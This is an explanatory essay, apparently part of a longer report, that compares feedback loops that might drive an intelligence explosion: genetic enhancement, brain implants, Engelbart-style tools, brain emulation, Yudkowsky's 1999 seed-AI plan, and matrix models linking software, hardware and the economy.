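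It is uncertain how much people with genetically raised intelligence would achieve. IQ tests compare people with one another, so a predicted score far above any that people have reached has no clear meaning. The polygenic scores are based on ordinary tests of reasoning, but a great scientist also needs judgement, persistence and good problems to work on.

Cloning would be a simpler way to get a few exceptional people. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that cloning the most able donors would produce children three or four standard deviations above average, without anyone needing to know which genes matter. It also explains that cloning can't drive a feedback loop, because a clone's genes are no better than the donor's. Many jurisdictions ban human cloning, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has done it.

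All these people would still have to grow up, and a child conceived in 2027 would not turn 25 until about 2053.

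## Brain-computer interfaces and networks of people

Implants and better organisation can both make adults more capable, so neither route has to wait for children to grow up. Engineers with brain implants could become more able and then design better implants. A group can improve itself without surgery by building tools that help its members think and work together, then using those tools to build better ones. People were doing versions of this long before computers existed, but nobody has started the loop with implants.

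### From electrodes to words

A brain-computer interface records activity in the brain and turns it into commands for a machine. The most capable systems use electrodes implanted in the brain, usually in the motor cortex, which controls movement. When someone whose speech muscles no longer work tries to say "p", their motor cortex still produces the signals for that sound.

News India Times' *She lost her voice* describes an implant from the American company Paradromics that records these signals with more than 400 electrodes. A thin wire under the skin carries the signals to a transmitter in the chest, which sends them to a computer. Software works out which speech sounds the person was attempting, combines them into words and sentences, and displays the result or reads it aloud.

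In a trial by the BrainGate research group, participants type with a brain implant by attempting finger movements. Each key corresponds to one finger moving up, pressing down or curling. Ten fingers with three movements each give 30 keys, enough for the alphabet, a space and some punctuation. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports that one participant reached 22 words per minute with 1.6 per cent of words wrong. The other participant has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He reached 47 characters per minute, or about nine words, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Inside the neural implant letting paralyzed patients type*.

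Speech implants are faster. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, published in 2026, describes a man with ALS who used a speech implant at home, without researchers present, for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words per minute and rated 92 per cent of his sentences as at least mostly correct. When researchers gave him words to say, the system got more than 99 per cent of them right.

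That is no faster than in 2023, when *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* reported 62 words per minute from another participant, but the earlier system got 23.8 per cent of words wrong. That participant also spent about 25 four-hour sessions training the software, according to UA.News' *Brain implant helped woman communicate 62 words per minute*. A year later, *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* reported 90 per cent accuracy after less than two hours of training and 97.5 per cent in the longer run. Recent progress has therefore been mostly in accuracy and convenience, although each result comes from a single person.

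Elon Musk's company Neuralink runs one of the larger sets of trials. It announced 21 participants in January 2026, and Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) put the number above 30 by November. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) repeats the company's claim that participants have typed at 40 words per minute, and Neuralink is aiming for 140.

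### Restoring a lost function

A brain-computer interface that produces 56 words per minute can help someone who cannot speak keep a job and talk to family, but an engineer who can already talk at 160 words per minute would gain nothing from it.

None of these trials tested whether an implant can raise intelligence above the normal range. They recruited people with paralysis or impaired speech and measured how well participants could communicate or control a device. Neuralink comes closest to beating healthy people at moving a cursor. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), the company says that people using a mouse average 8 to 10 bits per second, and that one participant exceeded 10 in his first week. Moving a cursor slightly faster doesn't make anyone better at designing implants, so the first step of the loop is still hypothetical.

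### Ten bits per second

Musk expects much larger gains. He wants a connection fast enough for "symbiosis" with AI because he thinks fingers are too slow. On the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*), he predicted that users would reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within five years. English carries roughly one bit per letter, so a million bits per second would be about two long novels every second.

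Bostrom objected in *Superintelligence* that the bottleneck is the brain's slowness in making sense of data, not its connection to the computer. The eyes already deliver far more data than anyone can use. A healthy person can get most of the benefits of an implant from a screen and a keyboard, without the risks of brain surgery.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates how slow that work is from the number of possible actions a person effectively chooses among each second. An expert typist produces 120 words per minute, or ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, which gives 10 bits per second. The optic nerve can carry up to 100 million bits per second.

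Slow fingers don't seem to explain the low figure. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor memorises a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and one record holder inspected it for 5.5 seconds, so he absorbed about 12 bits per second before he began to solve it. If movement were the main limit, inspecting the cube should have taken far less time than solving it, but the two took similar times.

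Applying Zheng and Meister's figure of one bit per character to the implants gives a rough comparison.

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| BrainGate typing, faster participant | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink typing, best claimed speed | 40 | 3.3 |
| Speech implant in everyday use | 56 | 4.7 |
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
| Ordinary speech | 160 | 13 |

Implants can therefore improve only by a factor of about two before they reach the supposed limit. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and that a telephone would serve him as well as an implant.

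The limit is less exact than the slogan suggests. Their own survey includes estimates of 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 39 for speech in 17 languages. The estimates differ partly because researchers count information in different ways. *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle's response on Paradromics' website, puts the bottleneck at less than 50. Paradromics has a commercial interest in a higher figure, but even 50 is far below Musk's million.

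All these measurements come from people using their ordinary senses and muscles. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) accepts that a faster stream of plans or meanings might exist inside the brain, but doubts that an implant could turn it into much faster communication. More electrodes would pick up half-formed words, cancelled movements and passing moods along with what the person wants to say, and the user would still need time to choose and confirm the message. Extra electrodes are still useful for accuracy, because even a slow message can be hard to find in noisy signals.

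The bandwidth argument is incomplete because communication speed is a poor measure of the quality of ideas. A brilliant engineer and a mediocre one can type equally fast. An implant that directly improved memory or reasoning would make engineers more capable even if they still communicated at 10 bits per second.

To contribute to an intelligence explosion, a brain-computer interface would have to change what the brain does, which is much harder than recording attempted movements. Jiang uses piano playing to explain part of the difficulty. Copying a pianist's brain activity into someone else would work only if it matched that person's hands, muscles, senses and habits of correcting mistakes. Stimulation might speed up practice, but the brain and body would still have to learn together. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write facts and abstract ideas into the brain, an ability that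 would matter more for engineering than playing the piano.

### Joining brain and machine

Supporters of the route reply that a good enough connection would make the brain's speed less important, because the brain and the computer would think as one system. *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds*, an essay its author calls speculative, argues that brains and artificial neural networks represent information in similar ways. If so, fairly simple software could translate between them, and a person could use an AI model's knowledge almost like their own. According to the essay, the only fundamental bottleneck is the speed of reading from and writing to the brain, and working implants are feasible within a few decades.

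If the essay is right, Zheng and Meister's limit might not apply, since it describes how people use keyboards, voices and eyes. Nobody has tested such a system. Current trials mostly translate motor cortex signals into words or cursor movements, so they are weak evidence that software could exchange abstract thoughts with the rest of the brain.

Even if brain-computer interfaces worked, most of the improvement would come from the machine. McConaghy, in *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, expects the electronic part to offer more than 100 times the brain's storage and computing power. The slow connection would limit it at first, but as the connection improved, the electronic part would match and then far exceed the biological part. The last step in his sequence is a mind made entirely of silicon. He insists that the result would still be "you". That may matter a great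 deal to the user, but the electronic part is the one that developers can copy, retrain and replace every few months.

Human speed also limits the joined system if the person has to approve every important step. If the machine can carry on without approval, it could probably do most of the same research without a brain attached. An implant could still contribute if brains had some ability that AI lacked, such as the judgement about research problems that Anthropic's staff think they still have. But researchers can already supply that judgement by typing a sentence to an AI agent.

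### Surgery, approval and learning

Implants do better than genetics on the cycle-time test but are still slow. Surgery and learning take up little of the cycle. The Paradromics operation took four hours, and the faster BrainGate typist calibrated the software with as few as 30 sentences.

Most of the delay comes from development and testing. STAT's *Neuralink can now study its brain implant in humans* (2023) reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Neuralink to begin human trials in May 2023. The first operation followed in January 2024. In November 2026, three and a half years after the first permission, the implant was still experimental. The FDA had just allowed a "pivotal" trial, a more advanced test of safety and effectiveness, and further trials may follow before Neuralink can sell the device. A strategist told STAT that Neuralink was almost two decades behind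 its peers in testing on people.

Approval for healthy engineers would presumably take longer, because a risk that is reasonable for a paralysed patient may not be for someone who can use a keyboard. McConaghy expects consumer demand and fear of AI to overcome this reluctance, perhaps first in smaller countries. If each cycle took five years, which would be quick, the implant loop could run five times in 25 years. In that time, a genetic loop would run about once and a six-month AI loop 50 times.

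Existing users can get new decoding software without another operation, so the software can improve much faster than the implanted hardware. But this mainly strengthens the case for AI as the main driver. The BrainGate typing system uses a neural network to turn brain signals into characters and a language model to correct them. Advances in AI thus improve implants directly, while implants have not yet sped up AI research in any comparable way.

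Nobody has measured the strength of the implant loop. It would probably be very weak if implants only sped up the connection between brain and computer. An engineer who spends one hour of an eight-hour day typing would get at most 14 per cent more done if typing took no time. A strong loop would need implants that improve thinking. No trial has shown that in a healthy person, so the loop is far from the threshold, and it is hard to estimate how far.

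### Engelbart's tools for making tools

The computer scientist Douglas Engelbart tried to increase human ability without connecting a computer to the brain. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he treated a person's language, tools, methods and training as parts of one system that designers could improve together. To show how much tools matter, he tied a pencil to a brick and asked how civilisation would have developed if writing had always been that awkward. He proposed helping computer programmers first, because they could use their new abilities to build the next set of tools.

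His laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute did much of this. It developed the mouse, linked documents and ways for people in different places to edit the same text. The laboratory used its own tools every day and demonstrated them to an astonished audience in 1968, but no runaway improvement followed. It lost much of its support in the 1970s, several of its researchers moved to Xerox, and the tools took decades to reach ordinary offices.

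In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson used this history in a debate with Yudkowsky about whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. In his blog post *Engelbart As UberTool?*, he compared the laboratory to an imaginary company that uses its tools to improve its tools until it overtakes everyone else. Hanson thought Engelbart had about as good a chance as anyone could expect of making such a plan work, because he had the right technology, an unusually accurate vision of it and a skilled team. More generally, Hanson argued that progress comes from many innovations scattered across the economy, and that a small group can rarely improve faster alone than by trading with everyone else.

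Yudkowsky called Engelbart's project "insufficiently recursive" in the title of his reply. Engelbart's tools made it easier to write, find and share ideas, but they didn't change the human brains that had to produce those ideas. An AI that redesigned itself would improve the part that does the thinking.

Yudkowsky's explanation fits the arithmetic better. If a third of a programmer's work is writing, filing and searching, even perfect tools for those tasks can raise output by at most half. More money would have let Engelbart's team reach that limit sooner but would not have removed it. The team's failure is therefore only weak evidence against a loop in which AI does the research itself.

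Hanson's explanation still partly applies to such a loop. Engelbart's team depended on computers and programming methods from elsewhere, and today's AI laboratories depend on outside chip factories and their rivals' published ideas. If most of a laboratory's progress comes from outside, automating its own staff will speed it up less than the staff's share of the work suggests. This is a better argument against one laboratory getting far ahead than against the whole industry accelerating.

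### Larger and better-connected groups

Networks of people can improve without someone like Engelbart. Printing, scientific journals and the internet let researchers build on the work of strangers, and some of those researchers improved the networks. Bostrom counted better networks as a route to superintelligence because a large group can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone.

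This route does well on the distance test because the loop is already running. Its cycle can also be short. A team can take less than a week to change how it shares code, but reforming universities or training a new generation of scientists takes years.

The main doubt about better networks is whether their effect is strong enough. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity kept falling during the decades when email, search engines and online databases spread. It might have fallen faster without these tools, but they were not enough to reverse the trend. A laboratory can also run more copies of an AI model, whereas a network can recruit only people who already exist until more grow up.

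The Jones model can be used to estimate roughly how much research would gain from better coordination. At λ = 0.6, a thousand researchers produce about 63 times as many ideas as one. If perfect organisation removed all duplication and delay, raising λ to 1, they would produce 1,000 times as many, a gain of about 16-fold. That would transform science, but it could happen only once. Real organisations would gain less, because some duplication is unavoidable when nobody knows in advance which approach will work. Groups whose members combine different skills might gain more than 16-fold, though specialisation also makes coordination harder.

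Engelbart's successors might contribute more to an intelligence explosion by organising AI agents than by organising people. If thousands of agents mostly duplicate one another's work, the software loop may stay below its threshold. A method that helped them divide up problems and share results could then have a large effect, because the number of agents can keep growing.

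## Emulating human brains on computers

Whole brain emulation would let a research group expand without waiting for more people to grow up. Once the group had a working software copy of an engineer's brain, it could add another engineer by copying the file. The developers wouldn't have to work out how intelligence arises, because they would be copying a brain that already has it. But the copy would have to be very accurate, and nobody has yet copied even a worm's brain that accurately.

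### Scanning, translation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, divided the process into scanning, translation and simulation. To scan a brain, technicians preserve it with chemicals after death, cut it into extremely thin slices and image every slice under a microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide, so the images must show details of about 5 nanometres. In the translation step, software follows each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses where neurons connect, and estimates how each neuron and synapse behaves. In the simulation step, a computer uses these estimates to calculate how every neuron changes from moment to moment, while the simulated brain exchanges signals with a simulated body in simulated surroundings.

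Sandberg and Bostrom think emulating a brain requires little understanding of the brain as a whole, just as someone who knows the letters can copy a book in a language they can't read. But emulation assumes that some manageable level of detail is enough. A programmer can make a laptop run games written for an old console without modelling the electric currents in the console's chips. If brains have no similar level below which details stop mattering, emulation may be infeasible. Most experts at a 2007 workshop thought the right level was somewhere between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them.

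A model can also imitate a brain's behaviour without reproducing what causes it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which could copy the writer's style but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary. A true emulation would remember the event or report that it didn't. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a similar test for animals, in which researchers train an insect or snail before scanning it, then check whether the emulation responds as trained. Nobody seems to have run this test yet.

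### From a fly to a person

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps the whole brain of a female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. A map of a male fly, including its nerve cord (the equivalent of a spinal cord), followed in September 2026. Januszewski and Jain call it the largest brain map to date in *A connectomics milestone* (2026), and Popular AI's *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (2026) puts it at about 166,700 neurons.

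Researchers have mapped only tiny samples of mammalian brains. The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers about a cubic millimetre of the visual cortex. According to *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, it contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, but people have checked only some of the neurons. A human sample of similar size contains about 16,000 neurons, of which researchers have fully checked 104.

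| Brain | Neurons | Share mapped so far | Cost of a full map at $100 per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 139,255 | All | $14 million |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 0.2 per cent | $7 billion |
| Human | about 86 billion | less than a millionth | $8.6 trillion |

The $100 per neuron is Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate for recent work on zebrafish larvae. The original worm map, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, so the cost has halved roughly every five years. At that pace, a mouse map would cost less than $1 billion in about 15 years, and a human map would in about 70. Costs could fall faster, because researchers had modern AI tracing methods for only the last part of that period. But mammalian neurons are large and have complicated shapes, so $100 is probably too low for them today.

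Storage is a smaller problem than cost. Images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 billion one-terabyte drives, but the best compression methods could reduce that to about 20 million.

### What the wiring predicts

A wiring diagram alone predicts more than sceptics might expect. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned the map of the female fly's brain into a very simple model. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives, which fade over time, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. The more synapses connect two neurons, the more strongly one affects the other. Each neuron excites or inhibits others depending on which chemical a separate analysis predicts it releases. The team could adjust only one number, the strength per synapse.

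They then activated 106 types of neuron from the brain's feeding region, one type at a time, in both the model and living flies. They had genetically modified the flies so that light would switch on the chosen neurons. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds through, and ten of them did. Of the 95 types that the model predicted would have no effect, four made at least some flies extend it.

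That is 95 per cent accuracy, but a model that always predicted "no effect" would have scored 87 per cent. More impressively, the model found ten of the 14 types that had an effect, with only one false alarm. The details of the wiring also mattered. When the team stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fired every time. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100 simulations.

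Models of other animals have had narrower successes. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, worm models that include a body and surroundings reproduce some basic behaviours, and a model built from zebrafish wiring accurately predicted activity in a circuit that controls the eyes.

### What the wiring leaves out

Two failures of Shiu and colleagues' fly brain model show why a wiring diagram isn't enough to emulate a brain. The model missed the role of a cell type called Usnea, which triggers feeding in real flies. The team suspected that Usnea uses neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that the model leaves out. When they disrupted a gene needed to make neuropeptides in those cells, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been switched off. The model also wrongly predicted that a cell type called Phantom would have no effect. Phantom inhibits other neurons, but every neuron in the model is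 silent at rest, so inhibition alone has no activity to suppress.

Electron microscopes show where neurons touch but reveal little about the molecules that determine how strongly a synapse acts. Counting the synapses between two neurons gives only a rough estimate of the connection's strength. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* found that strong connections were mostly the same in different flies, but that connection strengths were surprisingly variable, even within one animal. A model of a typical fly can tolerate errors in connection strength, but a copy of a particular engineer may not if her skills and memories depend on the exact strengths.

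The rules by which synapses change with experience may be the most important omission for an intelligence explosion. An emulated scientist who couldn't form lasting memories would forget each experiment soon after finishing it, and could hardly lead a research project.

Recording a living brain could fill some of these gaps, but it is much harder to scale up than mapping, because a preserved brain can be imaged for years while a living one has to keep working with instruments in or around it. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has captured more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of a zebrafish larva's brain, half of a worm's neurons and 1 per cent of a mouse's, usually too slowly to catch every signal. They therefore recommend learning how structure determines function in small animals, then using those rules to infer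 what nobody can record in mammals. They are also hopeful about expansion microscopy, which swells tissue so that synapses are visible under light microscopes and keeps labels that identify molecules.

The mouse project is a step toward emulating a brain. The researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then mapped the same piece of brain. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* describes an artificial neural network they trained to predict the neurons' responses to any video. The network is useful for research, but it imitates the neurons' outputs without reproducing how they work.

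### The virtual fly of March 2026

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and began to eat. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, says that Eon's chief executive then seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

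Eon's own explanation, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It describes software that turns tastes and virtual dust into activity in sensory neurons, runs Shiu and colleagues' brain model for 15 milliseconds, and reads the activity of a few output neurons. These neurons set the fly's speed and direction or start an action such as cleaning. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, determine how the legs move. The team chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body. Vision has almost no influence on what the fly does, and learning, hormones and states such as hunger are largely missing.

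The claim to have uploaded a fly angered some neuroscientists, and Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports accusations of "gross misrepresentation". Neuroscientists at the University of Washington replied with an experiment, *The digital sphinx*. They connected the wiring diagram of a legless worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The virtual fly learned to walk, so lifelike walking is poor evidence that a model contains the right brain.

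Reviewers pointed out weaknesses in this experiment too. The team didn't check whether a random network would have done as well, and a worm's wiring can produce rhythms that might have helped with walking. Shiu and colleagues did run such a check, by shuffling their model's connections. So the evidence for the brain model is considerably better than the evidence that the model makes Eon's fly move as it does.

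Eon's mouse plan looks very ambitious beside these results. Current mapping projects aim for 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent of a mouse brain. Without much faster mapping, Eon would have to guess most of the wiring to finish an emulation by 2028.

### How AI speeds up brain mapping

Brain mapping already depends on AI. International Business Times Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* quotes Gerry Rubin, a senior scientist on the male fly project, who was a student in 1971 at the laboratory that mapped the worm. His colleagues had bought a giant computer to trace the neurons. After about two years they realised it was far too weak, so they printed photographs and did the tracing by hand with coloured markers.

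For the map of the male fly, one AI model filled in small gaps between pieces of tissue, and another followed each neuron through the images. According to The New Indian Express's *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*, people checked the results, and the developers used their corrections to improve the software. The map took about four years.

Zanichelli and colleagues report that the newest AI tracing methods make at least ten times fewer errors of some important kinds, which brings the cost of human checking down to about the cost of taking the images. Better tracing will therefore soon save less, since it doesn't make the images cheaper. Further large savings would have to come from faster microscopes, which AI may help design but people still have to build and run.

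### Researchers who can be copied

Brain emulation is far from being achieved, but its feedback loop could be very strong. The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 1994 that the economic effects would be immense. Training a scientist takes decades, but a company could copy an emulated scientist as fast as it could obtain computers to run the copies. The workforce would then grow with the supply of computers instead of the birth rate.

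If a company set a thousand emulated copies of a good neuroscientist to work on reducing the hardware that emulations need, the feedback loop would be the same as in the Jones model with automated researchers, except that it would start with workers who have human judgement. An accurate emulation of a researcher could do everything she could do at a desk, so the loop would be almost fully automated from the start.

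Emulations could also run faster than people. At ten times human speed, four years of study would take less than five months. An emulation could try changes to its own simulated brain and restore a backup if they went wrong, which Pearce's biohackers could not do. But a company that had copied a brain without understanding it would have to find improvements largely by trial and error, and each failed trial might harm a person.

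AI already has most of these advantages without brain scans, and AI researchers would probably be much cheaper to run than emulated people. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified mouse brain needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One of the best AI chips can do the calculations fast enough but holds only 288 gigabytes. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons, so at the same memory per neuron, one emulated person would need roughly 4,000 to 9,000 chips. A data centre with 100,000 chips could hold between 11 and 25 people. By contrast, Chan and colleagues roughly estimated that OpenAI's computers could do the work of 20 million researchers if AI models became good enough.

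This comparison uses today's chips and software, and both would probably be much better by the time anyone had scanned a human brain. The emulated researchers might also find early ways to run emulations with much less computing power, since much biological detail may turn out to be unnecessary. But the first emulations might be too few to speed up research much, and nobody has measured how quickly such improvements would get harder to find.

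### Brain-inspired AI

Research on emulation could also produce better AI before it produces an emulated person. Sandberg and Bostrom list brain-inspired computing among the likely by-products and mention the risk that AI will overtake emulation. To emulate a brain that learns, neuroscientists must discover the rules by which its synapses change with experience. An AI developer who knew those rules could build them into an artificial network without scanning a brain. People learn a language from far fewer words than today's AI models need, so the brain may well use methods worth copying.

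This argument conflicts with the main attraction of emulation, which is that researchers may succeed without understanding how the brain produces intelligence. They might know every local rule and still have little idea why the brain as a whole works so well. The argument is strongest if the missing ingredient is a simple learning rule, and weakest if intelligence depends on millions of details of the wiring.

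There is little evidence yet that brain maps improve AI. According to Popular AI, developers have used the male fly map to build networks that play Doom and Minecraft, park cars and trade Bitcoin. Given the digital sphinx, such demonstrations prove little unless the developers also show that a network with shuffled wiring does worse. To speed up AI research, fly wiring would also have to do better than the designs developers already use.

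### The distance still to go

The weakness of brain emulation is that its improvement loop would take a long time to start. Once the loop was running, a cycle of software improvements could be as short as an AI laboratory's, because it wouldn't involve waiting for people to grow up or operating on them. Scanning a new brain would take much longer, but not every cycle would need one.

Few forecasts put a date on the first human emulation. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) simulated progress in scanning, computing and neuroscience under many different assumptions, and found a significant chance of human emulation before 2064 if it is possible at all. The model predates the fly maps and the recent progress in AI tracing, both of which could bring the date forward.

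Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, so the field could grow a lot. Sandberg and Bostrom expect extra money to help most with scanning and computing power, because companies can buy more microscopes and chips. It would help less with gaps in neuroscience, such as how synapses change during learning.

Emulation could still matter most if AI stopped improving before it could choose research problems and judge results as well as people do. Emulated researchers would already have that judgement. If AI doesn't stall, it will probably do much of the remaining work on emulation.

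## Whether speeding up AI matters more than speeding up other fields

AI will probably cross the threshold first, because its feedback loop has the shortest cycle and has recently become much stronger. But if AI research already has more people and money than it can use, someone with a career or a billion dollars to spend might still bring an explosion closer by putting it into chips, factories or human intelligence. In 1999 Yudkowsky argued that AI was the best place to intervene, but his reasons fit the AI research of that time better than today's.

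### A computer, a compiler and an excellent mind

In *Re: Singularity?* (1999), a message to an email discussion list, Yudkowsky compared AI with quantum computing. He guessed that, without special effort, desktop quantum computers and the first AI more intelligent than a person would both arrive in 2020. But speeding up quantum computing took an expensive laboratory, he wrote, while speeding up AI took only "a desktop computer, a compiler, and an excellent mind", so volunteers could help. He also thought that the first steps in AI would pay for themselves soonest, and that hundreds or thousands of separate efforts could combine. In an open-source project, where everyone shares the code, anything that sped up one participant would speed up all the others.

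*The Plan to Singularity* (1999) turned this into a programme. A small institute would write the core of an AI system and give it away. Companies would use the system to find bugs and make software cheaper, and an industry would grow around it. The industry's profits and volunteers would then help build a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than people but can redesign itself. Yudkowsky estimated that the institute needed about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years.

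In an appendix, he guessed when each technology would arrive if nobody intervened and none of the others helped. He put molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) at 2010 or earlier, adults with brains re-engineered for greater rationality at 2015, and both AI and headbands linking brains to computers at 2020. People modified as children would start to contribute in 2030, and uploading (brain emulation) would arrive in 2040.

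Yudkowsky chose AI even though, going by these dates, it was not the closest route to greater intelligence. He thought money and talent could make it arrive sooner, whereas uploading was further away and much harder to speed up. He wanted a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he expected nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world.

### How the premises held up

The premise about cost doesn't hold for the most capable models, which now take enormous amounts of money and computing power to develop. Yudkowsky foresaw that the last stage would need rented supercomputers. But in his plan he rejected the idea that AI needed only a few simple principles and a lot of hardware, and he expected most of the difficulty to lie in brilliant program design. Today's neural networks are much closer to the approach he rejected, and AI now looks more like his description of quantum computing.

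Somebody with one computer can still find a better training method, as volunteers do when they compete to train NanoGPT. But some of the most valuable methods show little benefit in small runs, so an outsider might discover one without being able to tell that it is valuable.

Yudkowsky soon dropped open collaboration from the plan. In a note added after he founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he wrote that the institute no longer intended to use open source and that a private team might need fewer resources than he had thought. The idea that efforts combine has held up better, because researchers read rivals' papers and change jobs. Burtsev shows that improvements shared between organisations can make AI research as a whole self-amplifying even when no single organisation is.

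For example, suppose each unit of improvement at one of two laboratories leads, in the next cycle, to 0.7 units there and 0.4 at the other. Alone, either laboratory's progress would fade. But if both start with one unit and learn from each other, each makes 1.1 units of improvement in the next cycle and 1.21 in the one after. If secrecy halves what each learns from the other, each makes only 0.9 units in the next cycle, and progress at both fades. Most of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to keep more of their best systems to themselves, which would reduce how much one company's progress speeds up another's.

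Of Yudkowsky's claims, the one that AI would pay off early came closest to being right. He called source code the natural domain of AI and wanted the first product to be an intelligent debugger. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, and sales to programmers help pay for the next model.

His 2010 target was far too early. GPT-2, released in 2019, could handle tasks that take people about two seconds. His unassisted guess of 2020 was also too early for an AI that surpasses people generally, but it was better than his other guesses. Molecular nanotechnology and adults re-engineered for rationality have not arrived either, and AI has come much closer to its predicted form than they have.

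### A network of fields

Two fields can strengthen each other as the two laboratories do. Better chips speed up software research, and better software helps engineers design chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the Jones model to a network in which research and automation in one field raise the productivity of research in others. It also adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

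A matrix, or table of numbers, can record how much each field helps itself and the others. In this invented one, every number already allows for ideas getting harder to find:

| A 1 per cent improvement in | Leads to a further gain in software of | Leads to a further gain in hardware of |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.8 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| Hardware | 0.3 per cent | 0.5 per cent |

Suppose that software and hardware both improve by 1 per cent. One round later, software gains another 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 per cent and hardware gains 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 per cent. Repeating the calculation gives 1.06 and 0.41 per cent, then 0.97 and 0.31. The hardware gain soon settles at about a quarter of the software gain. After that, both shrink to 88 per cent of their size each round. The factor of 0.88 is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue. If it were above 1, each round of gains would be larger than the last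 and the acceleration would sustain itself.

Adding 0.1 to any one of the four numbers strengthens the network, but by very different amounts.

| What gets stronger by 0.1 | Dominant eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88 |
| Software's effect on software | 0.96 |
| Software's effect on hardware | 0.94 |
| Hardware's effect on software | 0.90 |
| Hardware's effect on hardware | 0.90 |

In this example, strengthening software's effect on itself does the most to bring the threshold closer. Making AI better at designing chips is a close second, well ahead of strengthening either of hardware's effects, because better chips also help improve software.

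Different numbers reverse the ranking of the two fields. Suppose software research has run short of chips for experiments, so software's effect on itself is only 0.4, while automated chip design has raised hardware's effect on itself to 0.7. With the other two numbers unchanged, the eigenvalue is 0.78. Adding 0.1 to software's effect on itself raises the eigenvalue to only 0.80, while adding 0.1 to hardware's raises it to 0.86. Whether speeding up software or hardware matters more therefore depends heavily on how much chips limit AI research, and Whitfill and Wu's two analyses reached opposite conclusions about that.

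The eigenvalue determines whether the two fields can sustain acceleration together, but the speed also depends on how long improvements take to arrive. With rows of (0.9, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.8), neither field can sustain acceleration by itself, but the eigenvalue of the pair is 1.1. If every round took six months, the effect of an improvement would grow by about 21 per cent a year. If gains in hardware took three years to arrive instead, the pair would still be above the threshold, but the effect would grow by only about 7 per cent a year.

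### Estimates for software, hardware and the economy

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives rough estimates for the software loop and two hardware loops. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and better ways to make them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories and mine the raw materials.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone accelerates | Room for improvement in effective compute |
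|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a model (months) | about 50 per cent | about 10^12 times |
| Chip technology | Adapting factories and making new chips (many months) | about 65 per cent | about 10^6 times |
| Chip production | Building factories (years) | about 80 per cent | about 10^5 times |

The three feedback loops, from fastest to slowest, are software, chip technology and production, and the slower ones are more likely to accelerate. Chip technology looks likely to accelerate because its r has been about 5, although that figure includes spending on equipment as well as thinking. In production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so output more than doubles if they also improve the technology at all. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75 per cent for software and chip technology together, and 90 per cent for all three.

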